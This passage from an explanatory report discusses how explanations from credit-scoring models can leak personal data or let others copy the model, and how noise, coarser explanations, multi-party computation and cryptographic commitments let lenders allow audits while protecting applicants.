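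An attacker could achieve some of this success without explanations, because people's details are partly predictable. In one test on the income data, random guesses had an average error of 0.193, and an attack using Shapley values reduced it to 0.077. The same attack on LIME explanations had an error of 0.188, hardly better than guessing. However, Luo and colleagues designed the attack for Shapley values, so one designed for LIME might do better.

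The researchers ran these attacks on explanation services from Google and Microsoft and on IBM's software, which makes this the most realistic of the experiments. But they trained the models themselves and ran the IBM software on their own computers, so they tested tools a bank might use, not a bank's actual system. They later withdrew one mathematical proof because of an error, but the measured results don't depend on it.

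The attack matters only if the attributions reach someone who doesn't already have the facts. A good refusal letter states the income and number of missed payments the lender counted, so a thief who steals it can read those facts without running the attack. The danger is greater when an organisation treats attributions as anonymous and shares them more freely than it would share the applicant's file. Luo and colleagues give as examples companies that send explanations to outside firms for analysis and customers who post theirs on social media.

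Removing a sensitive fact from the model may not keep it out of the explanation. In a study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, Duddu and Boutet inferred people's race or sex from attributions even when the model had used neither. They could do this because other facts were correlated with race and sex, and the pattern of attributions differed between groups. A lender that never asks about ethnic origin could therefore send out explanations that let someone else guess it.

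### Copying the model

An applicant who works for a rival lender can copy the invented lender's formula from a single accurate letter. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) that one gradient explanation reveals every weight of any linear model, however many facts the model uses.

They also copied more complicated models that recognise handwritten digits. For one neural network, they needed 10 questions to reach 95% accuracy when the answers included gradients, and 1,000 when the answers included only predictions. Gradients helped less with large networks that recognise objects in photographs, reducing the number of questions by a factor of about ten.

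Decision trees don't have usable gradients because their output changes in jumps, but other kinds of explanation can reveal how a tree works. According to the 2026 review, Khouna and colleagues used counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees, and whole collections of them, exactly. The invented lender's five hundred trees might therefore be less secret than their complexity suggests, if the lender gave precise counterfactuals to anyone who asked often enough.

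Copying a lender's model mainly threatens the lender's trade secrets. A rival that reconstructs the model learns how the lender weighs income against missed payments, but not whose data the model was trained on. Milli and colleagues mention leaks of training data only as one of several reasons to keep a model secret, along with competition and gaming.

A copy of the model can still make attacks on people easier. Someone who has the applicant's attributions but doesn't know the model's weights can copy the model and use the copy to recover her income. An attacker can also query a copy as often as necessary without the lender noticing. However, the lender shouldn't treat every attempt to copy its model as an attack on privacy, since a researcher could use a copy to check whether the lender treats men and women differently.

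### No explanation is always unsafe

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that "no explanation family is uniformly unsafe", because the risk depends on what the attacker wants, what the attacker already knows and how the explanation is released. For example, SmoothGrad did not reveal whose records were in the training data in Shokri and colleagues' tests, but Milli and colleagues found that it helped them copy a model about as well as ordinary gradients did. A lender that chose SmoothGrad to protect the earlier borrowers in its training data might therefore have let others copy its model.

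A more detailed explanation does not always leak more. An explanation that lists the creditor and date of each missed payment is far more detailed than a single number, but it reveals nothing about other borrowers as long as only the applicant sees it. An attacker could learn much more about the model from a chart of gradients that hardly anyone can read. Developers can also alter explanations to weaken the signals attackers look for, as *DeepLeak* (2026) does.

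Oksuz and colleagues found only four studies on recovering people's details, compared with 13 on copying models and nine on membership, with one study counted under both copying and membership. Most of the evidence comes from pictures or standard tables of data, and there is little on explanations written by language models. One of the most striking results, an AUC of up to 0.93 for Liu and colleagues' attack, came from small photographs of animals and objects, not credit records.

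Shokri, Pawelczyk, Luo, Milli and their colleagues all attacked models they had trained themselves. Their experiments show that explanations can leak data, but not how often those from deployed lending or hiring systems do. A careful lender may have a less overfitted model than those in the experiments, and it can refuse to answer anyone who enters a stranger's details. But it may also hold much more data about each person, and its attackers may have years to collect explanations.

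The lender could measure its own risk better than any outsider because it knows whose records it used. It could run published attacks on its model, with and without the explanations, and report how many borrowers the attacks identify at a low false-alarm rate. It should also report results for small groups separately, since an attack that finds 1% of all borrowers might find half of those with an unusual history.

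## Ways to allow checks while protecting personal data

A lender whose explanations leak personal data can protect that data without withholding explanations. It can add random noise to the figures it publishes, make its explanations less precise, let a trusted body inspect the records and share only the result, or use cryptography to prove that it followed its own rule. These methods protect different people. For example, noise that hides an earlier borrower's data doesn't protect an applicant whose explanation letter is stolen.

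### Noise in published figures

Suppose campaigners ask the lender how much living in a particular district affects people's chances. Datta, Sen and Zick answer such questions in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* by replacing one fact with a random value and checking whether the decisions change. In their example, a moving company's software approves 20% of the women who apply. Randomly changing the gender in their files makes no difference, but randomly changing the weight they can lift raises the approval rate. The software is therefore using strength rather than gender, even though the two are correlated.

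The lender can do the same with districts, drawing the replacements from a public list. An applicant's result is −1 if the lender refused her but would have approved her in any other district, and 1 if it approved her but would have refused her in any other district. The lender then publishes the average result for a group. Someone who knows every result in the group but one can use the average to work out the missing result.

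Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what the lender publishes, guards against this. The condition is

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

D is the real data, and D′ is the same data with one person's record replaced. M is the procedure that produces the published figure, including its random noise, and S is any set of figures it might produce. The condition must hold for every S, whichever person's record is replaced.

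The lender chooses the privacy setting, ε, and a smaller value gives more protection. When ε is 0.5, any result is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with the applicant's record as with another record in its place. An attacker who knew all the other records and thought there was a 50% chance that the last one was the applicant's could become at most about 62% sure that it was.

To meet the condition, Datta and colleagues add noise from a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, called the Laplace distribution. Its scale, which is the average size of the noise in either direction, is

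noise scale = largest change one record can cause ÷ ε

One record can move one person's result from −1 to 1, a change of 2, so it can move the average of n people by 2 ÷ n. At a privacy setting of 0.5, the scale is

for 1,000 people: (2 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.5 = 0.004

for 20 people: (2 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.5 = 0.2

Suppose the true average is −0.15 in both groups, meaning that living in the district reduces approvals by 15 per 100 applicants. For the group of 1,000, the lender might publish −0.147, and anyone could see the problem. For the group of 20, the published figure would have a 24% chance of being zero or positive, which would suggest that living there did not reduce their approvals.

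Datta and colleagues had the same difficulty with census data. The noise barely changed their results for large groups, but they concluded that comparing the 311 Native American people with everyone else would need a lot of noise. The lender could wait until it had ten years of data on its small group, which would reduce the scale of the noise from 0.2 to 0.02, but the unfair treatment could continue in the meantime.

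Each extra figure the lender publishes also reduces privacy. If it publishes the influence of ten facts and wants to keep the overall setting at 0.5, it can give each fact a setting of only 0.05. The scale of the noise then rises to 0.04 for 1,000 people. For 20 people it rises to 2, which is as wide as the whole range of possible answers.

Error rates for large groups are a better use of this limited budget. In the earlier example, the lender wrongly refused 150 of 1,000 creditworthy people in group B. If the group's size is already public, one record can change this rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so the noise has a scale of 0.2 points. The lender might publish 15.2% instead of 15%, and the gap from group A's 5% would still be obvious.

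A promise of differential privacy means little without the value of ε, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. When ε is 0.5, the probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.65. When ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) aims to help organisations judge such promises. NIST, the American standards agency that published the guidelines, gives the example of a software vendor who says that nobody in a database can be re-identified.

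### Private explanations for one applicant

An explanation of a single refusal can also draw on other people's records if the tool fits its simpler model to real cases like the applicant's. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) describes a method that fits the simpler model in small steps and adds noise at every step, so no single record has much effect on the explanation.

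They tested this on film reviews at a strict privacy setting of 0.1. On average, 3.9 of the five words their method rated most influential were also among the five chosen by LIME, which adds no noise for privacy. But they had about 8.8 million reviews in which to hide each record. Smaller datasets need more noise for the same setting, so a lender with a few thousand past borrowers shouldn't expect such close agreement.

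Every explanation uses some of the privacy budget, so the lender would eventually have to stop giving them. Patel and colleagues therefore reuse earlier explanations. If a new case is very close to one already explained, their system returns the old explanation without using more of the budget. Otherwise, it may use an old explanation as a starting point. In their tests, the system used most of its budget on roughly the first 100 requests.

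Reusing explanations has drawbacks for a lender. People with unusual circumstances have few neighbours, so explaining their decisions uses more of the privacy budget. An applicant may receive an explanation that the lender calculated for someone else, which could be hard to reconcile with a legal duty to explain what the lender did with her own data. The privacy guarantee covers the records used to produce an explanation but not the people who request one, so reuse could reveal something about the earlier applicant.

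The noise doesn't protect the applicant's own report either. Suppose the lender adds a little noise to hide other people's data, and her attribution for income comes out as −0.121 instead of −0.12. A thief who knows the formula and the average income of 40,000 euros can still calculate:

40 + (−0.121 ÷ 0.01) = 27.9

Her real income is 28,000 euros, so the noise has hidden almost nothing. To hide it properly, the lender would have to send her much the same report whether she earned 28,000 or 48,000, and then the report couldn't explain how her income affected her score. She needs ordinary security instead. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encrypting stored reports, restricting and logging access to them, and limiting how long the organisation keeps them.

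### Noise in training

The lender can also protect earlier borrowers by adding noise while it trains the model. Any explanation calculated from that model alone then has the same protection, however many people ask for one. However, the noise makes the model less accurate. Patel and colleagues' model for judging whether a film review was positive was right 83.6% of the time when trained without noise. Training with noise reduced this to 81% at a setting of 10, 74% at 2 and 52% at 0.5, little better than tossing a coin. A lender that accepted such a loss would refuse many more people by mistake.

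In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding noise during training stops the attack on a model that predicted from brain-wave recordings whether a person's eyes were open. Counterfactuals had raised the attacker's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

| Privacy setting in training | Model's accuracy | Attack without counterfactuals | Attack with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
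| No noise | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

At a setting of 3, the model lost nine points of accuracy, and the attack with counterfactuals did slightly better than before. One likely reason is that the tool for finding counterfactuals used the training data directly, and noise in the model can't protect data that reach the attacker in another way. The low figures are also less reassuring than they look, because an attacker who is right 26% of the time about a yes-or-no question could reverse every answer and be right 74% of the time.

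Ezzeddine and colleagues also tried training on fewer records, choosing those the model was least sure about. In a second task, identifying which building a phone was in from its Wi-Fi signals, a model trained on 10% of the records was as accurate as one trained on all of them. Training on fewer records means that fewer people can be identified as part of the training data. The people whose records remain may be no safer, but a lender with a million old files should at least check whether it needs them all.

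### Coarser explanations

A less precise explanation gives an attacker less information. In an earlier example, a past borrower needed 9,000 euros more income to get a loan and a similar outsider needed 5,000, so an attacker could use the difference to guess whose record the lender had used. If the lender rounds these amounts up to the next 10,000, both people get the same answer. But the refused applicant, who needs 12,000 euros more, would hear that she needs 20,000. She might spend years trying to earn 48,000 euros when 40,000 would have been enough.

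*DeepLeak* tested this approach on 15 explanation methods for models that classify pictures. For methods with settings, the researchers searched for safer ones, such as covering larger patches of a picture when testing which parts mattered. For the others, they capped the largest attributions, removed the smallest and added noise. These changes cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%.

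A large percentage cut can still leave a serious leak. For one method and one set of pictures, the attack found 43% of the training pictures before the changes, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others, and it still found 20% afterwards. The starting figures may also be too high. In a first attempt on another set, the attack found at most 0.52% of the training pictures. It did much better once the researchers practised on non-training pictures from a different kind of data, so it may partly have learned to tell the kinds of data apart rather than recognise training pictures. The approach also has no mathematical guarantee, so a new attack could undo the gains.

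The 3.3% figure is very weak evidence of how useful the explanations are to people. *DeepLeak* counts an explanation as useful if it stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly, so giving every applicant the same explanation, such as "your income was too low", would earn a perfect score. For several methods, usefulness by this measure rose after the researchers added noise, and they acknowledge that the noise contributed to the increase.

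Ezzeddine and colleagues used more relevant measures for their counterfactuals: how large a change each one required and how many facts it altered. The size of the change stayed about the same under most privacy settings. But even a small change can be impossible to make, and the researchers call for studies of whether people can use these explanations. The lender could test this by sending some applicants the precise letter and others the coarse one, then comparing how many find planted errors in a practice file and how many can say what would get them the loan.

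The lender also has to test everything it releases together. Oksuz and colleagues describe a defence that disguised a model's confidence scores but left its explanations alone. Attacks that used the explanations still had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5.

Some details in a letter explaining a lender's decision can be exact without exposing earlier borrowers' data, such as the number of missed payments the lender counted against the applicant. If the letter said "several" instead of "three", the applicant couldn't tell that two of them were somebody else's.

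### Answers without the files

An auditor usually needs an answer rather than the files themselves. She may need to know how many creditworthy people in group B the lender refused, but not their names or debts. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) uses "structured transparency" to describe arrangements that enforce who may learn what, when they may learn it, and what they may do with it. A sniffer dog is a simple example because it can show that a bag contains no bomb without revealing what else is inside.

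Three obstacles make it hard to allow checks while protecting personal data. Once somebody has a copy of a file, the owner can no longer control what happens to it. Sharing one fact can also reveal others, as when a customer proves her age with a driving licence that shows her address. And an inspector who sees all the data could misuse it, so somebody has to watch the inspector.

Trask and colleagues break the solution into five parts, which an audit of the lender could include as follows.

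| Part | In an audit of the lender |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The test runs on applicants' files without the auditor reading them |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to one applicant |
| Input verification | The auditor can confirm where the data came from |
| Output verification | The auditor can confirm that the lender ran the right test correctly |
| Flow governance | Neither side can change the permitted tests alone |

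A simple form of input privacy needs only addition. Suppose three lenders buy scores from the same credit agency, and each has too few applicants from a small group to draw any conclusion. They want to know how many creditworthy people in the group they refused in total, without telling each other their own counts. Each lender splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

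| | Piece for lender A | Piece for lender B | Piece for lender C | Real number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 40 | −25 | −12 | 3 |
| Lender B | −18 | 30 | −7 | 5 |
| Lender C | 9 | 16 | −21 | 4 |
| Total | 31 | 21 | −40 | 12 |

Each lender adds up the pieces it holds and announces the total. The three totals add up to 12, the right answer, although no lender has seen another's number. Real systems use numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that no one can infer from a single piece how large the original number was.

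This technique, secure multi-party computation, can also handle complicated calculations. For example, a lender that doesn't know its applicants' ethnic origin could combine its decisions with a statistics office's records and learn only the error rates. The parties must exchange many messages. Calculating directly on encrypted data instead requires fewer messages but much more computing power.

Output privacy, which means keeping the results of a check from revealing personal data, is a separate problem. If the number of refusals in group B rises from 150 to 151 on a day when the lender refused one person, anyone who sees both numbers and knows who was refused can tell that she belongs to group B. The parties can add noise to the results or wait longer before repeating a test.

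Input verification alone would not reveal the error in the credit file of the applicant who was confused with her namesake. The credit agency can digitally sign its data so that any change by the lender would show, but it would sign the namesake's debts too, because it believes they are the applicant's. She still has to see the data herself to spot the mistake.

The lender can combine these tools with tiered access. Anyone could see the routine results. Approved researchers and applicants' representatives could propose tests and receive the results, and a court's expert could open individual files if a result looked suspicious.

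Letting applicants propose tests would help catch problems that a judge reviewing files in private could miss. A judge who reads 25 random files will probably miss a secret deduction that affects one applicant in 100. A program can check 10,000 files as easily as 25, and would find about 100 people whose scores are lower than their income and missed payments justify. An applicant who suspects that her district lowered her score could request this test without seeing anyone's file.

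She could do so only if the rules allowed it. Trask and colleagues warn that these tools enforce whatever flow of information their designers choose, and that one must ask "ideal for whom?" If the lender chose the permitted tests, it could let the auditor calculate only its overall error rate, which is the same for both groups and hides the extra wrong refusals in group B.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

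Cryptography can also let the lender prove directly to the applicant that its decision follows from a rule it committed to in advance. Kroll and colleagues proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that decision-makers do this for each decision.

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. Before taking any applications, a lender publishes a string of characters calculated from its formula and some secret random numbers. Nobody can work out the formula from the string, and the lender can't later claim that it committed to a different one.

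Some commitments allow people to do sums with the sealed numbers. In hundredths of a point, the invented formula consists of a starting 50, 1 for each thousand euros and −10 for each missed payment. The applicant's software takes the three sealed numbers and calculates

sealed 50 + 28 × sealed 1 + 3 × sealed −10 = sealed 48

The lender then opens only the last envelope. It shows 48, so the applicant knows that the committed formula gave her 0.48, although she hasn't seen the weights.

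This could have caught the lender that lied about its formula to hide a deduction for her district. If the lender had committed to the formula it claimed to use, people in other districts could have detected the lie. Someone there with her income and payment record would get 0.63 from the lender, but the sealed sum would still open as 0.48. In CK's case, a court-appointed professor wanted at least 100 strangers' scores for this kind of comparison. With a commitment, each person could check their own score without showing anyone their file. Everyone would have to check against the same published commitment, though, or the lender could seal a different formula for each district.

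Revealing the scores can leak the lender's formula, because three applicants with suitably different facts could pool their scores and solve for all three numbers in it. To avoid this, the lender can keep each score sealed and prove only that it is below 60. This is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The amount of computing needed for a proof depends mainly on the size of the model. The lender's formula needs two multiplications per applicant, or 100,000 for 50,000 applicants. A neural network with 20,000 weights needs about a billion for the same people. A full proof has to cover every multiplication, and producing it takes far more computing than the calculation alone. A regulator could reduce this work by asking for proofs of only some decisions, chosen at random after the lender has made them. If the lender broke its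 rule for 1% of applicants, checking 300 random decisions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

None of this shows that the rule is fair or that the data are accurate. The lender could openly include the district in its committed formula, subtract 0.15 from the score of everyone who lives there, and still prove that it made no exceptions. It could also prove that it applied the formula correctly when its record of an applicant's missed payments was wrong.

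The lender could go further and prove a fact about the rule itself, such as that it ignores the district. Trask and colleagues expect that auditors will be able to test credit scoring for fairness in this way without anyone publishing the algorithm. But somebody has to decide what counts as fair before a computer can prove it. The lender with equal overall error rates could prove that those rates are equal even if its rule is unfair by another measure.

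### Which method suits which audience

The lender can combine the methods, because its audiences need different things.

| Audience | What the lender can provide | Whom this protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | The exact facts it counted, rounded counterfactuals, and a proof that it used the committed rule | Earlier borrowers and other applicants | Vaguer advice, and a proof that she needs software to check |
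| Auditor or regulator | Exact results of tests on every file, and single files if a result looks wrong | Applicants, except from an expert who opens their files | Building the system, and agreeing who controls the tests |
| The public | Error rates with noise, and the commitment | Applicants and earlier borrowers | Little or no information about small groups |
| Earlier borrowers | A model trained with noise or on fewer records | The borrowers themselves | Possibly less accurate decisions for later applicants |
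| Software company | Tests that run on the lender's computers, and invented cases | Applicants | Slower repairs when a fault appears only in real files |

Most questions people ask about a refusal can be answered with little conflict between explanation and privacy. The applicant can check her own record, and the public can compare large groups, without learning much about anyone else.

The conflict remains when the explanation is someone else's personal data, such as a passenger's complaint that a driver was rude. Even with added noise or cryptography, the driver cannot learn enough to defend himself without also learning who complained.

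Small groups are the other hard case. A regulator can see the exact figures for 20 people and order the lender to treat them better, but the 20 can't show the public the evidence. They might agree to publish it themselves, but if only 19 reveal their results and the lender releases the group's exact average, anyone can calculate the result of the person who refused.
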